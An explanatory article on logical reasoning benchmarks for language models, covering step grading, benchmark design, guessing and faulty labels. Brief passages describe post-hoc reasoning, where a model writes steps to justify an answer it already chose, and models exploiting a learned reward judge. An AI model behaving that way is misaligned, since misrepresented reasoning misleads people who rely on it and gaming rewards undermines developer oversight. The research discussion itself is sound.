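# Logical Reasoning Benchmarks and the Faithfulness of Step-by-Step Derivations in Language Models

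## What does it mean for a derivation to support its answer?

Deduction is the strictest form of logical reasoning because it allows a conclusion only if it could not be false while the premises are true. Researchers test language models on deduction with logical reasoning benchmarks, which are sets of short problems with known answers. A model reads some premises and a question, usually writes out a sequence of steps, and then gives an answer. The steps form its derivation, also called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. The usual score is outcome accuracy, the share of problems on which the final answer matches the reference label. Because this score checks only the final answer, a model can do well with derivations that prove nothing or lose marks despite a flawless derivation.

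A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It writes by predicting one small piece of text, appending it and predicting again, so its own earlier words become part of its input. A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained further to write a long derivation before it answers. A model family is a group of models from one developer and lineage, such as GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen, Llama or DeepSeek. Reasoning models can now do serious mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in May 2026. This does not settle whether the steps a model writes justify its answer, a question that arises even for a puzzle with three premises.

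### Premises, query and label

Take these three premises:

- Every wumpus is a tumpus.
- Every tumpus is furry.
- Alex is a wumpus.

The query is whether Alex is furry, and the correct label is "true". The nonsense nouns follow PrOntoQA, a benchmark that Saparov and He (2022) introduced in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. A model that reads about cats and carnivores may remember the answer instead of deriving it, but it has no useful facts about wumpuses to remember. The OpenAI model that Saparov and He tested did much better when the categories agreed with the real world than when they were invented.

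Premises entail a statement if the statement is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), who grade derivations with theorem-proving software in *Beyond Correctness*, use the standard notation P ⊨ C for premises P and conclusion C. To see that the wumpus premises entail "Alex is furry", try to describe a situation in which they all hold and Alex is bald. A bald Alex cannot be a tumpus, because every tumpus is furry. If Alex is not a tumpus, Alex is not a wumpus either, and that contradicts the third premise. So there is no such situation. In first-order logic, a formal language of objects, properties and relations, the same fact reads:

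∀x (wumpus(x) → tumpus(x)), ∀x (tumpus(x) → furry(x)), wumpus(alex) ⊨ furry(alex)

Here ∀x means "for every x" and the arrow means "if … then".

If the query is "Alex is not furry", the label is "false" because the premises entail the opposite. If the query is "Alex is brown", the label is "unknown" because the premises entail neither the statement nor its negation; they hold whether Alex is brown or white. The label is also "unknown" for "every tumpus is a wumpus", which reverses the first premise and is easier to mistake for a consequence of the premises. That statement is true if Alex is the only creature, and false if some tumpus is not a wumpus.

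Some benchmarks do not distinguish "false" from "not settled by the premises". *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) has a closed-world version, in which any fact that the premises cannot prove counts as false, and an open-world version, which adds the label "unknown". From the same premises, "Alex is brown" is false in the closed-world version and unknown in the open-world one. Zheng and colleagues keep only problems labelled true or false, and they observe that models often answer "false" when uncertain. This matters for derivations because, on such a test, a model that answers "false" merely because it failed to find a proof gets full credit whenever the label is "false".

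### Four ways for steps and answer to relate

A step is valid if the statements it rests on entail its conclusion. "Alex is a tumpus" is a valid step from the first and third premises. But validity is a property of each step, and a series of valid steps may not reach the answer. Saparov and He describe a case in which InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, had to decide whether a different Alex was hot. It correctly derived "Alex is a dumpus", and the premises included a rule that no dumpus is hot. Instead of using that rule, the model used another, that dumpuses are vumpuses. Its next steps were valid, but it then made up a rule to continue and finished with "Alex is feisty. True." when the correct label was "false".

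That derivation was not sufficient. A derivation is sufficient if its correct steps together entail the answer given. Only correct steps count because a contradiction entails everything in classical logic, so a derivation containing both a premise and its denial would otherwise entail any answer. Zheng and colleagues therefore set aside every step that the original premises do not entail, then test whether the remaining steps settle the query.

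The table shows four derivations for the wumpus problem.

| Case | Steps written | Answer given | Sufficient for that answer? | Outcome accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof | Alex is a wumpus. Every wumpus is a tumpus. So Alex is a tumpus. Every tumpus is furry. So Alex is furry. | True | Yes | Right |
| Proof with a harmless false step | Alex is a wumpus. Every wumpus is a tumpus. No tumpus is a wumpus. So Alex is a tumpus. Every tumpus is furry. So Alex is furry. | True | Yes | Right |
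| Right answer, no proof | Alex is a wumpus. Every wumpus is a tumpus. So Alex is a tumpus. | True | No | Right |
| Proof, then wrong answer | Alex is a wumpus. Every wumpus is a tumpus. So Alex is a tumpus. Every tumpus is furry. So Alex is furry. | False | No | Wrong |

"No tumpus is a wumpus" contradicts the premises, since Alex is both, but no later step depends on it, so the proof is complete without it. Zheng and colleagues give a real example from GPT-4o, which began a derivation with "The tiger eats the dog", a claim the premises neither established nor ruled out, and then proved that the dog needs the bear without using that claim. Sometimes the model corrects its own error. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) report such a case in *GRACE*, a benchmark of human-graded reasoning steps. In the problem, a man had sold a faulty bicycle, and a principle stated that selling goods one knows to be defective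 is fraud. Qwen3-8B first stated that the sale fitted the principle, then noted that the seller had known very little about the bicycle, and chose the right option. Such errors do not affect the answer, but they matter to a reader who wants to rely on a single step, because that step may be one of the errors.

The derivation with the right answer and no proof contains nothing false, but it never mentions furriness, and all its steps could be true even if Alex were not furry. A charitable reader can quickly supply the missing premise, but when there are fifteen premises to choose from, supplying what is missing may be most of the problem. A proof can also be about something else. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether Fiona is not big, it produced an argument that Anne is big and still gave the answer that matched the label.

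The definition of sufficiency has a loophole. Every statement entails itself, so if the premises entail the answer "Alex is furry", a derivation consisting only of that line passes, though few people would call it a proof. Limiting how much one step may do closes the loophole. Saparov and He call a step atomic if it takes exactly one application of a deduction rule. Their strictest score admits only atomic steps, while a looser one lets the model skip some steps. Logic does not determine how large a step may be, so whoever grades the derivations has to choose.

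A model can give a wrong answer after a correct derivation. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o used correct steps to derive that Bob is white and then got the final answer wrong. A reader who checks only the steps will find no fault, while outcome accuracy records a failure without showing that the reasoning was sound. Bad steps followed by a wrong answer are also common, but both kinds of grading count those as failures. Zheng and colleagues divide derivations more finely, into six classes.

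### Two senses of "faithful"

Researchers use the word "faithful" for two different properties of a derivation, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Pham and colleagues count a step as context-faithful if every claim in it is directly supported by the material supplied with the problem or validly deduced from that material. Process faithfulness is how accurately the written derivation reflects the computation that produced the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a test set for detecting failures of process faithfulness, describes one common failure as post-hoc reasoning, in which the model settles on an answer and then constructs steps to justify it.

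The complete wumpus proof is context-faithful at every step. Now suppose that the model picked "true" only because the premises contain the word "furry" and not "not furry", and that it didn't use the proof to reach its answer. The proof would still be context-faithful, but it would be process-unfaithful. Saparov and He found that InstructGPT could predict the labels almost perfectly on versions of their problems where this kind of word-matching revealed the answer. They removed the shortcut by adding a distractor sentence, which for the wumpus problem might be "every yumpus is not furry".

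Conversely, a derivation can be faithful to the process but not to the context. A model might write, "Alex is a pet's name. Pets are furry. So Alex is furry." If that association produced the answer, the derivation accurately records the computation, but it is unfaithful to the context because the premises mention neither pets nor names. The answer is still correct. Pham and colleagues found a similar shortcut in Qwen3.5-27B, which had to name the main airport of the city where a footballer's team has its headquarters. The passages did not establish where the club was. The model wrote that the club is in Bromma, a district of Stockholm. This is true and led to the right airport, but the model can only have recalled it from memory. The annotators marked the step unfaithful to the context. Nobody tested whether it was faithful to the process, though it is at least plausible that the model used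 the recalled fact to reach its answer.

Neither property guarantees sufficiency. Every step in the derivation that stops at "Alex is a tumpus" is context-faithful, and the derivation might accurately record what the model did if it stopped there and guessed.

Context faithfulness is also easier to check than process faithfulness, because a grader can compare the derivation with the premises. Process faithfulness depends on the model's computation, which, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can observe directly, so there is no ground truth to compare the text with. Their annotators relied instead on signs in the text. The most common sign among the derivations they judged unfaithful was step skipping, at about 24%. A skipped step shows a gap in the argument, but it is weak evidence about process because the model may well have computed what it did not write down. Experiments that alter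 the written steps and check whether the answer changes test process faithfulness more directly.

A system can be built so that its answer has to come from its derivation. One version of the model that Tafjord and colleagues trained generated a single one-step conclusion, added it to the premises, and repeated this until nothing new followed. It then checked whether the query was among the conclusions. A language model that writes freely and then answers is not guaranteed to base its answer on the steps it wrote.

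### Why the gap matters

People use the steps to decide whether to believe the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve, each with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the correct ones, and people who also saw the derivation, written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, accepted 76%. For wrong answers, the published figures imply acceptance rates of about 53% without the derivation and 55% with it. So the derivations helped people accept correct answers but not reject wrong ones. The paper draws a harsher conclusion, that derivations raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Each condition had only 25 people, so neither conclusion is secure.

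Readers also miss some defects much more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in derivations about moral scenarios and showed each of 800 people one derivation. Participants flagged 69% of derivations with a contradiction but only 39% of those with a missing step, the defect in the wumpus derivation that never mentions fur. Their trust in the system was largely associated with whether they agreed with its verdict. Moral scenarios have no proofs, so the exact rates may not carry over to logic problems.

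Training often does nothing to close the gap, because the reward depends on the answer. The *DeepSeek-R1* technical report (2025) describes two equally weighted rewards for the model's precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero: one for a correct final answer and one for putting the derivation between the designated tags. Neither depended on whether the steps were valid. The developers chose not to use a learned judge of the steps because they had seen models learn to exploit such a judge's weaknesses in large-scale training. This scheme gives the same reward to the complete wumpus proof, the proof with a false step and the derivation that stops short.

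Pham and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with a reward for its answers and their format. Its answer score on deductive problems rose from 50.7 to 53.5, but its average score for context-faithful steps, as graded by another language model, fell from 67.7 to 63.6. The faithfulness score did not fall for the 4-billion-parameter version and fell only slightly for the 8-billion-parameter one, so rewarding answers does not always make the steps less faithful.

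## What do logical reasoning benchmarks measure?

Published comparisons of models, like the training rewards just described, mostly count correct final answers. How well this count measures reasoning depends on the design of the problems, including which labels they allow, how many steps a proof takes, and whether there is a reference proof (a known correct derivation to compare with the model's).

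### Problems that a program generates

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced RuleTaker. A program picks up to 16 facts and 9 rules at random, derives everything that follows from them, and uses templates to put the result into English. In one item, Bob is big and round, big people are rough, and all rough people are green, so "Bob is green" can be proved in two steps. "Bob is kind" can't be proved, because the rule for kindness requires someone to be both young and round, and nothing makes Bob young. It is false only under the closed-world convention, which treats anything that can't be proved as false. Half the answers are true and half are false. The depth of a proof is the length of its longest chain of inferences. Depths in RuleTaker range from 0 to 5, and at depth 0 a given fact settles the question.

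ProofWriter uses problems of the same type. In a typical item, Charlie is blue and big, blue people are kind, kind people are young, and anyone big and young is quiet. A solver can conclude in three steps that Charlie is quiet. Tafjord and colleagues supply every possible proof of each provable answer, and some depth-5 questions have more than 3,000 proofs. A grader who accepted only one proof per question would reject many valid derivations.

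PrOntoQA avoids that difficulty because each question has only one proof. Saparov and He's program generates a single chain of 3 to 10 categories, picks a starting point and moves up the chain for the required number of steps. In one item, Fae is a cat, every cat is a carnivore and no carnivore is herbivorous, and the model must decide whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true or false. Every step applies modus ponens, which derives "Fae is a carnivore" from "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat". The sentences are regular enough for software to turn a model's derivation back into logic. But the benchmark is narrow, since a model could master it without reasoning about "or".

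Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, object to such limited rule sets. There are infinitely many valid rules of deduction, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1930 that a small set of basic ones, which the paper calls the axioms, yields all the others through multi-step proofs. Their benchmark, FLD (Formal Logic Deduction), uses only the axioms. A program generates a random proof tree of any chosen depth, then takes the leaves as premises and the root as the conclusion. It adds irrelevant premises of similar form and replaces the letters in the formulas with random phrases, which produces sentences such as "If an earthquake occurs, then the year ends." The labels are "proved", "disproved" and "unknown", and the program creates "unknown" problems by deleting premises that the proof needs.

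Proof depths in FLD are not comparable with those in other benchmarks because FLD breaks proofs into small steps. Deriving "if F then H" from "if F then G" and "if G then H" takes several steps in FLD, but only one in a benchmark that treats that inference as a single rule.

### Problems that people write

FOLIO (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) has a vocabulary of 4,351 words, compared with 101 for RuleTaker, because students and researchers wrote its 487 short sets of premises themselves. They based some sets on random Wikipedia pages and wrote others by filling a template of chained valid syllogisms with everyday content. One set lists six types of wild turkey and adds that Tom is a wild turkey but none of the first five types. So "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is true, "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is false, and "Joey is a wild turkey" is unknown. The most common reasoning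 depth is four, and 28.7% of the problems have a depth of five or more.

FOLIO also translates every premise and conclusion into first-order logic and checks the labels by running an inference engine over the formulas. Anyone can therefore test whether a conclusion follows from the premises, but FOLIO has no step-by-step proofs to compare with a model's. Writing the formulas exposed assumptions that people normally leave unstated, such as that if place A is in place B and B is in C, then A is in C. FOLIO includes these assumptions as extra premises.

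### Problems organised by inference rule

*LogicAsker* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this argument: either it is raining or Tom will play football; if it rains, the floor will be wet; the floor is dry; therefore Tom will play football. A model that answers incorrectly may have failed to infer from the dry floor that it is not raining, or it may have inferred this but failed to conclude that Tom will play football. A model may also answer correctly simply because it associates dry floors with football.

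Testing each rule separately makes a failure easier to locate. LogicAsker covers 34 basic rules, expanded to 208 by adding variables and words like "all" and "some". It turns them into yes/no questions with varied vocabulary, and includes common fallacies to see whether a model accepts them. LogicBench also tests rules one at a time, with yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Multi-LogiEval combines rules into longer yes/no problems, with questions such as "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?" Multi-LogiEval's average depth is only about 2.5, according to a comparison in *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of deeper proofs.

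### Examination questions and constraint puzzles

ReClor takes its questions from the GMAT and LSAT, which are admission tests for business and law schools. LogiQA uses English translations of questions from Chinese civil service examinations. Each question has a short passage and four options, but no reference derivation or defined proof depth. A common form is "which of the following, if true, would weaken the argument?" Suppose the argument is that a new bus lane made a street safer, because accidents fell in the year after it opened. The best option might be that accidents fell just as much on streets without bus lanes. Choosing it takes good reasoning, but it isn't deduction, because the option adds a new fact and the bus lane may still have helped.

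Pham and colleagues wanted to grade each reasoning step against the passage, so they needed questions that could be answered from the passage alone. They used the model Qwen3.5-27B to filter out the rest, which removed 65% of ReClor. The same filter and a minimum passage length removed 52% of LogiQA. These figures are rough because people checked the filter's decisions only on the test set, and a discarded question may still be a good examination question. Even so, a large part of what a ReClor or LogiQA score measures seems to be something other than entailment.

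In a constraint puzzle, the model has to find an arrangement that satisfies a list of clues. For example, Ann, Ben and Cal run a race without ties, Ben does not win, and Cal finishes immediately behind Ann. The only possible order is Ann, Cal, Ben. AR-LSAT, a benchmark drawn from the law-school admission test, contains such problems, and a program can generate larger ones and search all the arrangements to confirm that exactly one fits. Three runners can finish in six orders, so a random guess is right one time in six. The classic puzzle of five houses with five features each has (5!)⁵ arrangements, about 25 billion, so a random guess is almost certain to be wrong.

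Even so, a model can answer a puzzle correctly without proving its answer. If the puzzle is known to have only one solution, a model that happens to find an arrangement satisfying every clue can stop there. Its derivation then shows that this arrangement works, but not that every other arrangement fails.

| Benchmark | Source of the problems | Labels | Proof depth | Reference proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
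| RuleTaker | Program: random facts and rules | True, false | 0–5 | Yes, from the generator |
| ProofWriter | Program: random facts and rules | True, false; "unknown" in one version | 0–5 | Yes, every possible proof |
| PrOntoQA | Program: chain of categories | True, false | 1, 3 or 5 | Yes, exactly one |
| FLD | Program: random proof tree | Proved, disproved, unknown | Any | Yes |
| FOLIO | People | True, false, unknown | 0–7 | No, only formulas |
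| LogicBench | Inference rules | Yes/no or multiple choice | One rule | The rule itself |
| Multi-LogiEval | Combinations of rules | Yes, no | Up to 5 | The rules in order |
| ReClor, LogiQA | Examinations | Four options | Undefined | No |
| Constraint puzzles | Examinations or a program | An arrangement or options | Varies | Usually only the solution |

### How guessing inflates a score

Suppose a model solves a share k of the problems by valid derivation and guesses the rest, with success rate g. Its accuracy is then

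A = k + (1 − k)g

A model that solves 60% of the problems and guesses on the rest has an expected accuracy of 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 80% with two equally likely labels, and about 73% with three. In the two-label case, a quarter of its right answers are guesses. If A is accuracy and g is the chance of guessing correctly, the fraction solved is k = (A − g)/(1 − g). An accuracy of 85% therefore corresponds to 70% solved with two labels and 77.5% with three.

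In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) let models answer "uncertain" instead of guessing. They asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to write proofs in Lean, a formal language with software that checks every proof, and to answer "uncertain" when they could prove neither the statement nor its negation. On 100 yes/no problems from Multi-LogiEval, GPT-5 answered "uncertain" about 27% of the time, which always counted as wrong. When it answered yes or no, it was right 98% of the time, giving it an overall score of 72%. Guessing at random whenever it was uncertain would have raised its score to about 85% without it proving anything more.

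In practice g is rarely exactly one divided by the number of labels. Kim and colleagues note that Multi-LogiEval's deepest problems, at depth 5, all have the label "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" gets them all right. A model can also guess the answer from the wording, which Saparov and He try to prevent by adding distractor sentences. For a model that uses such a shortcut, g is close to 1 and its accuracy is almost no help in estimating k.

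Accuracy on questions a model can't solve can also fall below chance. Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, only on questions answered directly by a stated fact (depth 0), then tested it at all depths up to 5. It scored 53.5%, which by the formula with g = 1/2 implies that it solved 7% of the test. But it answered every depth-0 question correctly, and these made up 31% of the test. At depth 5, it answered only 11% correctly. It had apparently learned to treat anything absent from the text as false, which is less accurate than random guessing on facts that take several steps to prove. Wan and colleagues likewise found that most of the 2024 models they tested scored below 50% on yes/no questions about the rules each model handled worst.

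The formula also leaves out correct derivations followed by a wrong answer, which make accuracy understate the reasoning.

### Faulty premises and labels

A score also depends on the labels being right. Kim and colleagues asked their two models to prove each FOLIO statement and, in a separate run, to prove its negation. If the premises are consistent and the translation into Lean is faithful, at most one attempt can succeed, but both succeeded for several problems. Of the 203 problems they used, seven had contradictory premises and an eighth, in their judgement, had the wrong label.

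Four of the seven share a story in which one premise is that James works in the lab and another is that he neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job. The contradiction in the other three is less direct. Everyone who works in student jobs needs to earn money, and Hannah works in student jobs, so she needs to earn money. But another premise is that if she needs to earn money, then she does not need to earn money. It follows that she both needs to earn money and does not need to.

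Contradictory premises entail every statement, because there is no situation in which all the premises are true and the statement is false. Suppose the premises include both "James works in the lab" and "James does not work in the lab". From the first, it follows that "James works in the lab or the Moon is made of cheese". Since James does not work in the lab, the Moon must be made of cheese. The same steps can also prove that the Moon is not made of cheese. A model can therefore give either answer to such a problem and support it with a valid proof, but only the answer that matches the label is scored as correct.

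The eighth problem is more debatable. According to the premises, Beijing is in northern China. The statement to judge is that Beijing is in southern China, and it is labeled "uncertain". Kim and colleagues think the label should be "false". That is geographically correct, but it follows logically only if another premise rules out a city being in both regions, and they don't mention one.

Other problems are unclear without being contradictory. In Multi-LogiEval's sunburn question, the premises establish that the weather was sunny and that Alex did not get burnt. The answer is yes if the question means "if Alex got sunburnt, was it sunny?" but no if it means "did Alex get sunburnt, and was it sunny?", and the label is correct only under the second reading. One FOLIO problem lacks a premise it needs. It states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and it labels as "true" the conclusion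 that the country won the most at the last summer Olympics. Kim and colleagues point out that this conclusion requires a rule connecting medals won in a place with medals won at an event there.

Eight problems are about 4% of the FOLIO set. That share is small when models score 60%, but it matters a good deal when they score above 90%, because a model that disagrees with a label may then be right. There are probably more than eight, since looking for statements that models can both prove and disprove doesn't fully check the labels.

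### Which benchmarks still separate models?

Outcome accuracy almost immediately stopped being informative on RuleTaker's problems. Tafjord and colleagues compared their model, ProofWriter, with an earlier system, PRover, after training both on the same data. Both answered 99.3% of depth-5 questions correctly, but ProofWriter's proof exactly matched a reference proof for 86% of these questions, and PRover's for only 65%.

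Models without such special training took longer. In 2023, GPT-4 solved only about half of the FLD problems that Morishita and colleagues gave it, and it scored 53% on FOLIO's template-based stories. Those scores are now out of date. In *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues tested models on two-label problems that need at most three steps. On the deepest problems in one test set, GPT-4o without a written derivation scored 51%, about the same as guessing. The reasoning model o3-mini scored between 98% and 100% at every depth on all three test sets. Problems this short can no longer rank reasoning models, and PrOntoQA very likely can't either, because its proofs are at most five steps long and use a single rule.

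Near-perfect scores can also depend on how the problems are presented. Ariyani and colleagues trained smaller models on 100,000 of their problems, and most scored above 97% on new problems from the same generator. When they moved the simplest premises to the start of the list, which doesn't change the logic, the accuracy of one Llama model fell by up to 14 points. Its original score partly measured how well it had adapted to patterns in the generator's problems.

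FOLIO also no longer separates the two strong models that Kim and colleagues tested in 2026. GPT-5 scored 85.3% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.6%, a gap well within chance for 203 problems. On Multi-LogiEval they scored 72% and 71%. Both models had to write Lean proofs and could decline to answer, so ordinary prompting might give higher scores. Newer models are stronger, which leaves even less room for outcome accuracy to distinguish them. Examination questions still distinguish small models to some extent. On the questions that remained after Pham and colleagues' filtering, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 50.7 before extra training, while the 4-billion and 8-billion versions scored 69.5 and 69.7.

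Scores spread out again when a model has to produce a proof. Wu and colleagues' LogicGraph has 900 problems with an average depth of six, each with between 2 and 19 different proofs. A theorem prover checks the model's steps. Models found at least one valid proof for between 12% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 96% (a preview of Gemini 3 Pro) of the problems. Some of that spread may come from the unusual instructions, which asked for as many separate proofs as possible in a fixed format. The Gemini model is already close to the ceiling on this measure, but it found only about 60% of all the available proofs.

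## How are single steps and whole derivations scored?

Grading a derivation requires a criterion for a good step and a rule for combining judgments of individual steps into a judgment of the whole. Saparov and He defined both precisely enough for a program to apply, and later scoring schemes build on their definitions.

### From sentences back to logic

PrOntoQA generates its problems from a small grammar, in which both "All cats are carnivores" and "Every cat is a carnivore" express ∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x)). Saparov and He showed each model eight solved problems before every question, which gave it plain sentences to imitate. Their program then uses the same grammar to parse each sentence of the model's derivation into a formula, and tries to prove that formula from the premises and the steps already proved. If it can't parse a sentence, it counts the step as wrong.

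The program checks each step for validity, atomicity and usefulness. The table illustrates these criteria with the problem about Fae the cat, where the model has to show that Fae is not herbivorous.

| What the model writes | Verdict on the last sentence |
|---|---|
| Fae is a cat. Cats are carnivores. Fae is a carnivore. | Strictly valid, atomic and useful |
| Fae is a cat. Fae is a carnivore. | Strictly valid but not atomic: the rule about cats is missing |
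| Fae is a carnivore. All carnivores are mammals. So Fae is a mammal. | Strictly valid and atomic, but misleading |
| Fae is a cat. Every cat is not herbivorous. | Broadly valid |
| Fae is a carnivore. Every carnivore is a cat. | Invalid |

A step is strictly valid if it follows by modus ponens, the only rule in the reference proofs. It is broadly valid if it needs a stronger set of rules, though the program checks for only one extra rule, which chains two generalisations together. A step is misleading if it starts from the reference proof but reaches a conclusion outside it. For example, "Fae is a mammal" follows from the premises but does not help show that Fae is not herbivorous. Validity and usefulness are therefore separate, and the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) notes that a step can lack both.

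A whole proof counts as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion. The strictest version of this score requires every step on the path to be strictly valid, atomic and useful, while the most lenient accepts any valid step. Steps off the path don't affect either version, so a proof can count as correct even if it contains invalid steps. For example, the proof that Alex is furry would pass despite its harmless false step.

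This is close to the definition of a sufficient derivation, and the lenient version has the same loophole. As published, the algorithm would accept a derivation that skipped every step between the premises and the right conclusion.

### Valid steps, poor choices

Saparov and He tested six OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation in 48 experiments of 400 problems each. Only the strongest, a version of InstructGPT called text-davinci-002, did better than chance. On five-step problems with invented categories, 93.2% of its steps were strictly valid, 2.4% broadly valid and 5.9% invalid. These figures add up to 101.5%, so at least one is slightly off. When the premises were in the reverse of proof order, the model proved only 54.5% of these problems, even by the lenient score.

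In most of the failed proofs, the model first went wrong when several valid steps were available and it took a misleading one, which led away from the goal. The longer it stayed off the reference proof, the less likely it was to return. Smaller models more often went wrong first by making an invalid step or skipping a step.

The high share of valid steps is therefore weak evidence of good planning. The count of misleading steps also understates poor planning, because the program labels a step misleading only where the derivation leaves the reference proof. In InstructGPT's derivation about whether Alex is hot, the program marks only one step as misleading, although the model's next conclusion, "Alex is a numpus", was no more useful.

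Two attempts to improve the planning made no significant difference. When Saparov and He drew 40 derivations per problem and kept the one with the most support, the model proved 56% of 100 sampled problems. When they showed it examples that explored a dead end and then backtracked, it proved 55%. In the failures they inspected, the model gave the wrong proof a higher probability than the right one, so searching for more probable derivations would not have helped.

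They also compared proof scores with outcome accuracy across all 48 experiments. Outcome accuracy correlated well with the lenient score but poorly with the strict one, and they concluded that it is a good measure of reasoning. That may be fair for PrOntoQA, where each problem has one short proof and distractor sentences block the obvious shortcut, but the result is weak evidence for trusting outcome accuracy on other benchmarks. The results are also more dated than the scoring method, since they are from 2022 and current models solve five-step chains easily.

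### When every step has to pass

FineLogic, the framework introduced in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025), is a much harder test. It reports the share of derivations in which all steps are valid, the share in which all are relevant, and the share in which all are atomic. A step is relevant if a later step uses its conclusion, so relevance, unlike usefulness in PrOntoQA, can be scored without a reference proof. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, judges validity and atomicity, with more than 98% accuracy on 200 human-checked steps.

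The table gives results for models given worked examples but no extra training, alongside their outcome accuracy on FLD, the benchmark of random proof trees. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Outcome accuracy on FLD | All steps valid | All steps relevant | All steps atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.3 | 7.6 | 56.2 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.3 | 13.1 | 33.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0 | 4.5 | 17.4 | 1.6 |
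| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.2 | 10.1 | 35.1 | 2.6 |

Zhou and colleagues measured outcome accuracy on four benchmarks but don't say which one they used for the step scores. It was very probably FLD. Their steps use labels such as "fact1" for given facts and "int1" for intermediate conclusions, as FLD's proofs do, and the flawed GPT-4o derivation they discuss answers a problem in FLD's style. The low validity scores would also be far more surprising if they came from PrOntoQA, where GPT-4o answered 99% of the questions correctly. The step scores come from the June 2025 version of the paper; a revised version appeared in November 2025.

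### How much of this is length?

A whole-chain score falls as derivations get longer, even if the model is equally accurate at every step. If each step is valid with probability p and errors are independent, a chain of n steps is fully valid with probability pⁿ.

| Chance that a step is valid | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
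| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

A model that gets 95% of its steps right produces a flawless ten-step derivation only about 60% of the time, so the same model looks much worse when scored on whole derivations than on single steps.

Length doesn't explain GPT-4o's score of 7.6%, though. If 95% of steps were valid, GPT-4o's derivations would have to be about 50 steps long to score that low, and DeepSeek-R1's would have to be about 40 steps long to score 13.1%. The reference proofs in the FLD test set have between 0 and 19 steps, with equal numbers of problems at each length. If a model wrote derivations of 1 to 20 steps equally often, and 95% of its steps were valid, about 61% of its derivations would be flawless. Its score would drop to GPT-4o's level if only about 60% of its steps were valid, and to DeepSeek-R1's if about 72% were.

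The paper gives no step counts, so the models may have written more steps than the reference proofs contain. But more than half of GPT-4o's derivations had no unused steps, which would be unlikely if its chains were long and rambling.

Some of these failures may be bookkeeping errors. The judge checks whether the premises that a step cites entail its conclusion, so a step that needs three facts but cites only two is invalid, even if the problem's premises do entail the conclusion. Proofs by contradiction raise a similar difficulty because they begin with an assumption, which isn't derived from any premises. If the judge received assumptions in the same form as other steps, it could have rejected sound proofs. Training on the format probably matters too, since one small model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on written proofs reached 40.9%.

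The judge's mistakes also compound across steps. If it wrongly failed 2% of valid steps, only about 82% of flawless ten-step derivations would pass. This effect is too small to account for the scores in the table, so GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 very likely made many real errors on these problems. Still, 7.6% is not a good estimate of how often GPT-4o had a proof.

The independence assumption also needs correcting. Problems differ in difficulty, so errors cluster in the harder ones. Suppose a model makes no errors on half its problems and gets 90% of steps right on the other half. If all derivations are the same length, its step accuracy is still 95%, but it writes flawless ten-step derivations about 67% of the time instead of the 60% expected under independence. Real whole-chain scores should therefore fall more slowly with length than the formula predicts, which makes it even harder to attribute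 the low scores to length.

### Dead ends, repetition and padding

When a model abandons one attempt and then finds a proof, the derivation can still pass FineLogic's validity test, since every step of the abandoned attempt may be valid. But it fails the relevance test, because no later step uses the last step of that attempt.

Repetition has the same effect. In the GPT-4o derivation that Zhou and colleagues discuss, the model derives that "lavishness" does not occur, then adds that one of the given facts confirms this. They count the added line as redundant, although a careful person might well write it. DeepSeek-R1 answered more FLD problems correctly than GPT-4o but had far fewer derivations with only relevant steps. It is a reasoning model, and exploring and rechecking could produce that pattern.

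Detours also lower the validity score indirectly, since each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If each step has a 95% chance of being correct, a five-step proof is flawless 77% of the time. Adding a five-step dead end before the proof lowers the chance that all ten steps are correct to 60%. The proof itself is no worse, and a test of sufficiency would ignore the dead end.

Averaging over steps avoids this harshness, but padding can raise the score. A derivation with one invalid step out of five scores 80%. If the model also copies out five premises, which are trivially valid, the score rises to 90%. The average also depends on how the text is divided into steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) follows a common procedure for free-form derivations and splits the text at paragraph or sentence endings. A ten-sentence derivation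 with one bad sentence scores 90% when split by sentence, but 75% when split by paragraph if it has four paragraphs. The all-valid verdict is the same either way, provided the judge finds the error.

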